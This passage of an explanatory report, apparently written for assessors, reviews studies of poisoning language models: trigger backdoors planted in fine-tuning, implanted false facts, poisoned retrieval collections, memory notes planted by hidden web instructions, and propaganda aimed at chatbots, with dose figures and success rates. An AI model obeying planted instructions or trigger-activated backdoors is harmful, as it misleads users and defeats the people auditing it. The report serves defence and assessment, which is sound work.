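Most organisations never pretrain a model, so the fine-tuning results are closer to their situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. On the curve they fitted, a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number needed by only about three. They warn that other curves would fit almost as well, but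 any of them would be nearly flat.

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. For the switch from English to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 0.09% of the largest dataset. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% after poisoning 90 examples, which were 2% of the 4,500 that taught refusal in a dataset of 24,500.

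An organisation therefore can't make a backdoor harmless by adding more ordinary clean data. It does control the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. Souly and colleagues found that, with a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 at the highest learning rate they tried to 90 at the lowest. Ninety is still a small number, and a low rate also makes the model slower to learn everything the organisation wants to teach it.

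### False answers to ordinary questions

A falsehood that reaches everyone must work without a trigger, so it has to compete with the truth. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this competition using continual pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished model on new text. They used four models with between 500 million and 7 billion weights. They paired each of 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, with a plausible wrong alternative. They wrote both versions in many styles, from news reports to forum posts, and varied the share of training items that were false.

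Some replies matched neither the true nor the false answer. These ambiguous replies typically made up 25% to 35% of the total. The last column below excludes them, assuming a share of 30%.

| Share of training items that were false | False answers among all replies | False answers among clear replies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, at most about 64% | 79–91% |

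The abstract of *Layer of Truth* states that more than 55% of responses flipped when 50 to 100% of the training items were false, but the detailed results reach that level only when at least 90% were false. Among the clear replies, the share of false answers roughly follows the share of false training items, consistent with the simple calculation for the flu vaccine.

These results are compatible with the finding about 250 documents, because in both studies the outcome depended on how much of the text relevant to a particular input was false. Souly and colleagues trained their models to respond to a phrase that clean documents did not contain, so all of the relevant text was false even when the false examples were 0.00016% of all the training text. Churina and colleagues changed the answers to questions that true examples also addressed, so their false examples had to outnumber the true ones.

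In Churina and colleagues' experiments, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which complicates the idea that well-documented facts are safer. The likely reason is that the training set contained only the facts under test. When 90% or more of it was false, the new text gave almost no support to the true answers that had appeared millions of words earlier in the models' training. A model's original knowledge may therefore give little protection during an update that contradicts it.

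The changes also came suddenly, after long stretches of training in which the model held steady, so a clean test halfway through would have meant little. In early versions, the poisoned models could justify their false answers with fluent explanations, which would make the errors harder for users to spot. When asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave unclear replies more often than the planted falsehood.

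Repeating a falsehood in more training documents makes a model more likely to accept it, but the effect levels off. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model of 8 billion weights on 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of the falsehoods with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The models and methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but 500 documents per falsehood had less effect than 250 documents had in planting a hidden trigger.

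False claims are also more likely to persist in a model if they are plausible. Slocum and colleagues tested whether developers could control what a model treats as fact by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion weights. They used tens of thousands of documents per claim, far more than most intruders could get past a reviewer. Conceivable claims, such as an invented career decision by a golfer, persisted. The model used them in related tasks and usually kept to them through four rounds of counterargument from a second model. Claims that contradicted basic science were less robust. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model applied the law in physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text that contained it. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer thinking made almost no difference. A slightly exaggerated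 vaccine risk is closer in plausibility to the golfer's decision than to the false law of gravity, so asking a chatbot whether it is sure would be a poor check.

Real misinformation usually combines a number with a story, and a model can learn one without the other. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. They trained a small model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, or 1.76% of the total. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text, then asked all the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires.

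After training on the false posts, the models described arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, against 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183. The other eight made the same claim with different numbers, such as 13, so an assessor who searched the answers for the false number would miss more than half of the false accounts. In a further test, passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but used the words "arrests for arson" still produced the claim in 58% of answers.

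This experiment covered one family of claims and one small model, with three training runs for each version. It still comes closest to addressing public opinion, because it used misinformation that people had actually posted and open questions like those people ask.

### Medical misinformation and the tests that missed it

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a much smaller amount of medical misinformation in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US government health agency AHRQ, gives their main conclusion that even a small amount of false medical text in the training data can produce a model that endangers patients. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital of neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, one of the study's leading researchers, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a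 widely used public collection of training text. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, puts the increase in harmful answers to prompts meant to elicit them at 4.8%. It does not say whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points. Either way the effect is modest, although it could matter a lot in a system that advises many patients. NYU Langone also names GPT-4 among the models that the team poisoned, which is probably a mistake, since only OpenAI can change GPT-4's pretraining data.

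A share of 0.001% is about six times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Such a small share may still have an effect because the false text is concentrated on one subject. If a medical topic takes up 0.01% of a training set, false text equal to 0.001% of the whole set is a tenth the size of all the text on that topic. The fraction would be larger for an obscure treatment.

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. These tests cover a wide range of subjects, so a falsehood on one topic affects few of their questions. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 questions. If poisoning changed 20 of a model's answers from right to wrong, its score would fall by only 0.14 percentage points.

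Fine-tuning itself can change the score far more than that. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about capital cities, its MMLU score fell by 4.39 points. The score of a copy trained on true statements fell almost as far, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be chance. Souly and colleagues tested their models on 100 easy science questions. The original model scored 95%, a cleanly fine-tuned version 50% and a poisoned version 75%, so someone who relied on that test would have suspected the clean version.

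Alber and colleagues also built a check that flags medical statements in a model's answers when a biomedical knowledge graph does not support them. The graph is a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and the diseases they treat. The check works with any model and runs on ordinary computers in close to real time. In tests it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review gives its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, as 81.3%, and its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful content caught, as 85.7%. These figures do not quite agree, since an F1 score of 85.7% implies a precision of about 80.3%. On either figure, nearly one warning in five was false.

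A larger share of the warnings would be false in a service where harmful answers are rarer than in the test. A knowledge graph can also check only the kinds of statement it records. It might catch an invented side effect but miss an answer that lists real side effects without saying how rare they are. The health agency would have to keep the graph up to date and guard it against the same intruders.

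An assessor can question a model directly about a suspected falsehood instead of using a benchmark, but the answers can overstate or understate how much the falsehood affects the model's other responses. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. The researchers then ran games in which a fixed program chose a capital using only the model's yes-or-no answers to other questions. The program chose the false capital in between 2.7% and 21.3% of games. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 altered facts when asked directly. Yet those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program's choice had changed from the true capital to the false one. The doses were heavy, with more than a third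 of the training text false in the models where the researchers measured it. Even so, an assessor should test a model's summaries and recommendations on a subject as well as its answers to factual questions.

### What later training removes

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test from start to finish whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive a chatbot's later rounds of training. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models to be helpful and harmless in the usual way. Three of their four attacks still had measurable effects afterwards, making the models write gibberish, reveal the hidden instructions in a prompt, or express false beliefs. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not survive.

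The false beliefs needed no trigger. They concerned 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as whether Texas is larger than California. On new wordings of the questions, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did. If the researchers divided the poisoned text evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, more than twice what Souly and colleagues used for their entire backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also reported that their gibberish attack lasted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. They did not reduce the dose for false beliefs, so their study does not show whether those would last at 0.001%.

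Results since then are mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights that carry out commands on a computer. It reports that one kind of backdoor survived three later stages of training at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, while another kind was much weaker. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a backdoor, planted in fine-tuning, that stopped working after a round of training on clean data about which answers people prefer. Souly and colleagues found that 100 or more corrective examples cut the success rate of their English-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Those examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, so a defender would have to identify the behaviour before writing them.

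Much of this fits the earlier account of training. Later training quickly removes what it directly contradicts. Safety training contains many refusals, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, but it rarely mentions the size of Texas, so it does little to correct a planted answer about it. The pattern has exceptions. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found safety training ineffective against backdoors they had planted by fine-tuning.

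For false facts, the tests by Tian and Rizoiu support the same explanation. They took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on text that did not mention the countries concerned. The models then gave the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Updating a model on other subjects therefore does not ensure that an old falsehood is gone. Training on the true capitals restored the right answers, but some decisions based on those answers were still wrong.

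### What to ask about a fine-tuned model

Suppose the health agency has fine-tuned its chatbot on 4,000 old enquiries and the nurses' replies, and later learns that an intruder had write access to the file. The assessor should find out how many examples the file holds in total and how many concern each sensitive subject. The 50 to 90 examples that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo would be about 2% of this file. If 60 replies were poisoned, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have roughly a one in five chance of missing them all. A larger file does not weaken a backdoor, but it makes the poisoned examples harder to find by reading. In a file of 100,000 replies, a reviewer who read 100 at random would miss all 90 poisoned ones about nine times in ten.

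An intruder who altered only a small percentage of a small dataset could still have altered most of the examples on one topic. If only 30 of the agency's enquiries are about flu vaccination in pregnancy, rewriting 27 of the replies would change 90% of the examples on that subject but less than 1% of the file. The chatbot would not necessarily adopt the falsehood, since Churina and colleagues used many more versions of each fact, and the agency's guidance pages would also shape the answers.

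It also matters who supplied the examples and who could edit them afterwards. The nurses' replies may have passed through a contractor who removed patients' names, a firm that scored them for quality and a developer who converted the format. Each could have changed them. The assessor should ask for the exact copy used in training, since a clean file in the archive proves little if the training program read a different one.

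To judge how well the truth is represented, the assessor needs to examine both the new training data and what the model learned in pretraining. A fact that appears on thousands of websites may have no support in the fine-tuning file. The agency can add correct, checked answers on the subjects where a falsehood would do most harm. Local and recent facts need particular attention because pretraining data contains little about them. For example, neither pretraining nor a reader's general knowledge would contradict a false opening date for this winter's vaccination clinics.

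The assessor should ask what training followed the suspect examples and whether any of it dealt with the same subjects. The assessor should then test the version that the public uses, after every stage of training. If the agency can afford it, the best comparison is a second model with the same starting point and the same training, but with a trusted copy of the data. Fine-tuning can lower scores and alter answers even when every example is true, and the assessor can separate those changes from the effects of tampering only by comparing the two models.

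## Judging the effect of altered documents that the AI looks up

A false document in a knowledge base changes an answer only under two conditions. The search has to retrieve it for the question that someone asks, and the model has to follow it over the other retrieved passages and over what it learned in training. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of such attacks, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Together they give a rough estimate:

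chance of a false answer = chance that the search retrieves the document × chance that the model then follows it

A planted text has almost no effect unless it both comes up in the AI's search and can sway the model towards the false answer. In comparisons by Zou and colleagues, when planted texts came up in nearly every search but did not support the false answer, the model gave that answer to only 1% to 6% of questions. When the texts could sway a model but never came up in the search, it gave the false answer to 1% or 2% of questions.

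### Two documents or two hundred

Suppose the health agency's chatbot retrieves five passages for each question. The agency has two short documents about this winter's vaccination clinic in a small town, and 200 that say the flu vaccine is safe in pregnancy.

If an intruder changes the opening date in one of the two clinic documents, both documents will almost certainly reach the model, and half of what it reads about the date will be false. The other three passages will be about something else, so they can't show which date is correct. A model that picked between the two dates at random would be wrong half the time.

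Suppose the intruder alters one of the 200 documents on pregnancy, and all 200 match the question equally well. The altered one then has a 5 in 200 chance (2.5%) of being among the five passages the model receives, and the other four will contradict it. Even if the model followed the altered passage in half of those cases, the falsehood would appear in only 1.25% of answers.

Some documents match users' questions better than others. The agency's main page on flu vaccination in pregnancy may come first for almost every question on the subject, and tampering with it would matter far more than tampering with an obscure leaflet. An assessor should therefore count the documents that come up for common questions, which may be far fewer than the agency holds on the subject. Searching with twenty typical questions and listing the results is enough for a first estimate.

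### Planted passages among millions

Zou and colleagues used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections, which held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million genuine texts. They chose a wrong answer to each question and added five false texts to support it. The system retrieved five passages per question. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, it gave the chosen wrong answer 88% to 99% of the time, even though the simulated attacker knew nothing about the search software. Without the false texts, it answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

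The scoring program counted any reply that contained the wrong answer. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the rates were mostly a little lower. GPT-4's rate on one collection fell from 97% to 92%.

The size of the collections did not protect them. The search found 89% to 100% of the planted texts, and the attack worked about as well on a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages.

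With five planted texts and five passages retrieved, however, the model often received only false ones. A more useful test varied how many of the five passages were false.

| False passages among the five retrieved | Questions that received the false answer, across the three collections |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44–54% |
| 2 | 64–76% |
| 3 | 78–84% |
| 4 | 88–93% |
| 5 | 99–100% |

When the model was given one false passage and four genuine ones, it gave the false passage's answer about half the time. It would never have done so if it had followed the majority. One likely reason for the false passage's influence is that the genuine passages didn't always contain the right answer, as also happened in Karpukhin and colleagues' tests.

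Giving the model more passages to read helped, but when the system retrieved 50, at most five of them planted, it still gave the false answer to 41% of the questions from one collection. Two more elaborate designs, which check whether the retrieved passages are relevant or useful, gave the false answer 73% to 87% of the time. Relevance is a poor filter because a false passage can be as relevant as a true one. An agent that searched in several steps did better than these two designs, giving the false answer 52% to 72% of the time.

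The planted texts changed answers only to the questions they targeted. Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 untargeted questions. The AI retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

A second AI that checks the first one's answers for errors is exposed to the same falsehoods if both use the same knowledge base. Zou and colleagues had a model judge whether retrieved passages supported 100 claims. After poisoning, for 97% of the claims, the model returned the verdict the researchers had chosen. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts poisoned document collections among the main threats to automated fact-checking. The survey found comparatively little, though growing, research on language models as the weak point in such systems.

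### One document per question

An intruder may manage only one edit before somebody notices, so a test with a single false document is closer to many real break-ins. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one false document for each of 100 questions from three public test sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and tried four models on each set. Across these twelve combinations, 61% to 91% of questions received the chosen false answer. Under the same limit of one document, texts of the kind that Zou and colleagues had used succeeded 22% to 46% of the time.

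These rates come from searching very small collections, because Lu and colleagues kept only the genuine passages that each test set links to the 100 chosen questions.

| Test set | Genuine passages in the full collection | Genuine passages searched | Searched passages per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 115–127 | about 1.2 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 200 | 2 | 74–80% |
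| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 9,139 | about 91 | 61–63% |

For Natural Questions, the 100 planted documents made up nearly half of everything the system could search. The system retrieved at least one of them for every question. On average, they made up more than two of the five documents retrieved, although only one planted document concerned the question being asked.

Such a small collection probably raises the success rate, because a planted document is almost certain to reach the top five and few genuine passages on the subject are left to contradict it. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the figures as results for the full collections, and the experiment doesn't show how much lower the rates would be there.

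They tested the effect of collection size once, by adding randomly chosen genuine documents to the HotpotQA collection until it held 100,000. The attack's success rate varied less than a rival attack's. However, the added documents were mostly about other subjects, so they would have competed little with the altered ones. A collection of 100,000 documents is realistic for an organisation, since GOV.UK Chat draws on 80,000 pages, but the 200 passages in the main HotpotQA test are unrealistically few.

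Attacks succeeded most often where each question had about one genuine passage and least often where each had about 91. This is consistent with thin coverage making a system easier to attack, but the test sets also contain different kinds of question, which could explain some of the gap.

The figures are also less precise than they look, because each comes from a single run of 100 questions. For one model on Natural Questions, the main test gave a success rate of 88%, while another test with apparently the same settings gave 71%. All four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights.

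### When sources disagree

The MS MARCO results can be used to roughly separate the two conditions. The search returned a planted document for 66% of the questions, and the models gave the false answer to 61% to 63% of all questions. By the formula above, the models followed a planted document more than 90% of the time when the search returned one. In those cases, usually only one of the five retrieved passages was planted and the other four were genuine.

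The same calculation gives 39% to 49% for the older texts in Lu and colleagues' tests, close to the 44% that Zou and colleagues had measured on MS MARCO with one false passage in five. Both kinds of text faced similar competition from genuine passages, so most of the difference probably comes from the texts. A majority of genuine passages therefore offers weak protection against one persuasive false passage, at least with models of this size.

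Poisoning sometimes fails, and Zou and colleagues give examples. They asked GPT-4 who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?" One retrieved passage falsely credited John Newton and a genuine one credited William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 correctly answered Dix. In another case, which asked for the name of a chemical ion, all the retrieved passages were planted, but the planted text also mentioned the right name and GPT-3.5 gave it. Zou and colleagues connect this to a known bias towards what a model learned in training.

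Such a bias helps only if the model learned the right answer in training. The carol is famous and the ion is in chemistry textbooks, but a model's training won't have covered when a town's clinic opens this winter. A model that looks up documents can also get well-known facts wrong. Lewis and colleagues' model usually failed to name the right leaders when it searched a copy of Wikipedia from the wrong year.

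None of these experiments used a leading commercial model from 2026. Newer models may be better at spotting contradictions, but they could also stick more closely to the supplied documents, as organisations usually want. An assessor can test this by placing a harmless false statement in a test copy of the knowledge base, next to genuine passages that contradict it, and asking the model about it in several ways.

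### Shifting the opinion in an answer

Many questions that matter to public opinion have no single right answer. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used controversial topics from the debate website ProCon.org, such as whether schools should use corporal punishment. They altered a few documents that already argued for one side so that the search ranked them higher, and the model then wrote its answer from a lopsided selection. A fact-checker might find no false statement in such an answer, because the bias comes from the documents that the search left out.

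Each answer scored 0 if it opposed the proposal, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported it. Between 30% and 57% of answers moved towards the chosen side, depending on the search software and on which of three older models wrote them. These figures include answers that moved only from opposed to neutral. When an untouched system answered the same questions twice, 7% to 10% of its answers moved by chance. With a defence that compares passages, 40% to 47% of answers still moved towards the chosen side.

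People forming an opinion usually ask more than one question, so *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested sets of up to 40 related questions per topic, after altering five documents for each topic and side. On the same scale from 0 to 2, the answers changed by about 0.49 on average. Answers from an untouched system already varied by 0.24, so the net effect was about 0.25, equivalent to one answer in four moving by one step, for example from neutral to supportive. The measure ignores direction, so some of the movement may have been away from the chosen side.

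Both teams also tested human readers. Chen and colleagues had 27 people use an unaltered system and another 27 use the altered one, then asked both groups to rate their opinions from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour).

| Topic | Side favoured by the altered system | Average after untouched system | Average after altered system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | For | 4.88 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
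| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 | −0.89 |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 | −2.04 |

The average difference was 1.2 points, a fifth of the scale's range, and all three differences were statistically significant. But the groups were so small that the size of each effect is very uncertain. For genetically modified organisms, the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from almost zero to 1.3 points.

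Gong and colleagues ran a similar test with 54 college students, who asked the system three rounds of questions on each of two topics, including whether people should become vegetarian. The researchers reported shifts of more than 16%. The two teams share several members, so this is not an independent replication.

In both experiments the researchers compared two groups after they had used the system, so some of the difference could reflect what the participants already thought, especially about a subject as divisive as medical aid in dying. Participants also gave their opinions straight after reading, before hearing from anyone else. The results show that tampering with a knowledge base can affect readers as well as the system's answers, but they are too weak to establish how large the effect on readers would be outside the laboratory.

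### False notes in an assistant's memory

Agent memory makes the retrieval condition easy to meet, because in simple designs a saved note doesn't have to rank highly in a search for the AI to read it. A false note then affects one session after another until someone removes it.

Suppose the health agency's assistant has saved a false note that the woman in our example once had a severe reaction to a vaccine. It may tell her to see a doctor before having any jab, this winter and the next. A medical editor who checked the knowledge base would find nothing wrong, because every guidance page is correct. Nobody else would get the same advice, so the agency would not see a pattern of complaints either.

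People are already trying to plant similar notes, but the known cases are advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to influence an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses promoting themselves, in finance, health, legal services and other fields. The companies hid these attempts behind web buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. When a user clicked, the link also carried an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

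Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The serious harms in its report are hypothetical, such as a finance chief committing millions to a supplier on the advice of an assistant whose memory contains a planted recommendation.

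The threat model that the security company Forcepoint published in August 2026 is also a scenario. In it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text hidden from human visitors names a certain company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. The user has no reason to connect the recommendation with the web page.

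TechRadar reports that researchers have demonstrated persistent memory poisoning in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also describes MINJA, an experiment presented in 2025 in which researchers sent an assistant only ordinary queries and had no access to its memory store. Across three models, they got false records into memory more than 95% of the time and changed later behaviour more than 70% of the time. A January 2026 paper on assistants for electronic health records cautioned that these figures came from idealised conditions. An attack like MINJA can harm other people only if the assistant shares its memory between users, so an assessor should check whether it does.

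In the observed cases, companies asked for favourable treatment, while the evidence for false facts in memory comes from laboratory studies. Neither covers an intruder inside the organisation. Someone with write access to the agency's memory database could alter the notes of thousands of users at once, without having to trick anyone into clicking a button.

Most assistants let a user view and delete the notes they have saved, so the user can remove a false one. But Microsoft points out that people may not realise anything is wrong, and a person who never opens the settings page will not find the note.

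### What a citation does for the reader

Many RAG systems, such as McKinsey's Lilli, cite the documents behind an answer. A citation can show where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. If an intruder has altered the health agency's page on flu vaccination, the chatbot will link to that page on the agency's own website. A reader who checks the link will find the same falsehood there and will probably trust the answer more as a result.

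Staff may trust an internal document even more, because they may know the colleague who wrote it and tend to assume that outsiders can't edit it. There may also be no public source to compare it with.

Material that nobody has vetted can also gain authority from appearing in a trusted source. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website may give the same weight to visitors' comments there. The same could happen inside an organisation if a shared folder holds approved guidance alongside drafts and uploaded files. An answer that cites "the staff handbook folder" sounds official even if it came from a draft or an uploaded file.

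Neither experiment on human readers compared answers with and without citations, so they leave open how much a citation adds to a falsehood's effect.

The citation also gives investigators a starting point that they would not have if the model had learned the falsehood in training. Staff can compare the cited document with an earlier version, and the edit history may show who changed it and when. If the agency stores each answer with its citations, it can search for every answer that relied on the altered page and estimate how many people received the falsehood.

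A citation can expose some tampering. If the intruder changed the copy that the search uses but not the web page, a reader who follows the link will see that the page and the answer disagree.

These benefits depend on what the system records. Once editors have corrected a page, a link to it shows only the corrected text, so the log should keep the exact passage the model received. The software should also take citations from the search results, because a model that writes its own references can invent them. For the same reason, Microsoft's advice to ask an assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references is only a first step. If the recommendation came from a saved note, the assistant may have no document to cite, or may cite a genuine page that doesn't support it.

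## What campaigns on the public web show about planted falsehoods

The public record of break-ins contains almost no evidence of altered data, so it can't show how often a planted falsehood would reach people. Some evidence comes from campaigns on the open web, where propagandists, marketers and fraudsters publish false claims that an AI might pick up. Several teams have counted how often chatbots repeat or cite such claims.

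People who run these campaigns have much less access than an intruder. They can publish a web page or comment on someone else's, but they can't decide what a model trains on or which pages its search returns. Their pages compete with others on the subject, and a moderator may delete their posts. An intruder with write access to the health agency's knowledge base would face far less competition, because the chatbot searches only the agency's own documents, and the falsehood would carry the agency's name. But the intruder would affect only that chatbot, while a false web page can reach many companies' chatbots. Success rates from public campaigns therefore can't simply be applied to a break-in.

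The researchers measured answers, citations and models' preferences. None of them tested whether readers changed their minds.

### Two counts of Russian propaganda

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, believes the network's purpose is to influence chatbots, not human readers. NewsGuard's March 2025 audit reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

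According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, the audit used 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. All ten chatbots repeated some of the network's disinformation, and seven cited specific Pravda articles. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) puts the repetition rate at 33.5% and lists ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Perplexity among the chatbots tested.

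Seven weeks later, researchers in Britain and Switzerland put 13 questions to four of the same brands: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question four times per chatbot in each country:

4 chatbots × 2 countries × 4 repeats × 13 questions = 416 answers

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported that only 21 of these answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

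Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but a third presented the Pravda article as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. The researchers did not count the "conflicting reports" answers as supporting the claim, but a reader of one could easily think that a debunked story was still in dispute.

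### How the choice of questions changes the rate

Alyukov and colleagues used 13 questions of three kinds. Three questions concerned well-known claims that major news organisations had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, including one on whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. The last five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as the number of weapons laboratories that the Pentagon supposedly supervises in Armenia.

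| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The chatbots cited Pravda in about 11% of answers to the ten obscure questions and in none of the answers on well-known claims, so the overall rate depends on how many obscure questions the researchers include. If only one question in 100 had been obscure, the rate would have been about 0.1%. NewsGuard chose every question from claims that the network had spread. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but neither its questions nor the 13 in the later study can show how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies should publish aggregated data on what people ask.

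Obscure subjects explain only part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those questions would have been only 13% (21 of 160).

The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, whereas their own prompts asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it as fact. NewsGuard also tested six other chatbots, which may have done worse. It did not publish its full list of questions or its rules for classifying answers, so outsiders can't work out how much each difference contributed.

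The lower figure is also uncertain. The 416 answers come from 13 questions, each asked 32 times in English on a single day, so one unusual question could noticeably change the result. The figure is also an average across chatbots that differed widely. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, citing the network in 35% of its answers to the obscure questions. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini never cited it, although Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim.

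### Deliberate grooming or a lack of better sources

NewsGuard attributes the false answers to the Pravda network "grooming" language models, which means flooding the web with false claims in the hope that models will learn them in training or find them in a search. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives.

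Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids instead. A data void is a subject with few reliable sources, so a search returns mostly poor ones. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but a chatbot that searches the web has the same problem. If someone asks whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, the search finds plenty of news reports that contradict the Kremlin's claim. But no serious newspaper has written about a precise number of secret laboratories in Armenia, so the Pravda story may be the closest match for a question about that.

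The pattern of citations fits this explanation. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if flooding the web had worked in general, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also doubt that the network deliberately looks for neglected subjects, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not the Western press has covered it. They point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, which is a good reason not to treat Dougan's boast as evidence of success.

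The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. NewsGuard's concerns what the network is trying to do, and the other concerns when it succeeds. A publisher that translates everything will fill some data voids without aiming at them, and readers get the same false answer whether or not the publisher targeted the void.

Citations also can't show whether the network has influenced what models learn in training, because a model could repeat a falsehood from its training data without citing anything. Two-thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, which cited no Pravda sites, so the cited documents don't explain most of the false answers. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out that Gemini had invented some of them, but thought this unlikely to be the main cause because several chatbots had given the same false answers to the same questions.

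Pravda's material could also reach a model indirectly through Wikipedia, which developers use for training. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes Wikipedia contributors who regularly used Pravda sites as sources. DFRLab asked whether this affects training but did not measure it. It did find the network's material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, the two chatbots that never cited Pravda in the later study, which is another sign that these results depend heavily on the questions asked.

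The idea of a data void is useful to an organisation whatever the Kremlin intends. The small town's vaccination clinic is a data void in the health agency's knowledge base, where only two documents cover it, and probably on the public web too. If the agency never publishes the clinic's opening date, a general-purpose chatbot may take the date from another site that gives one.

### From a web comment to a model's training data

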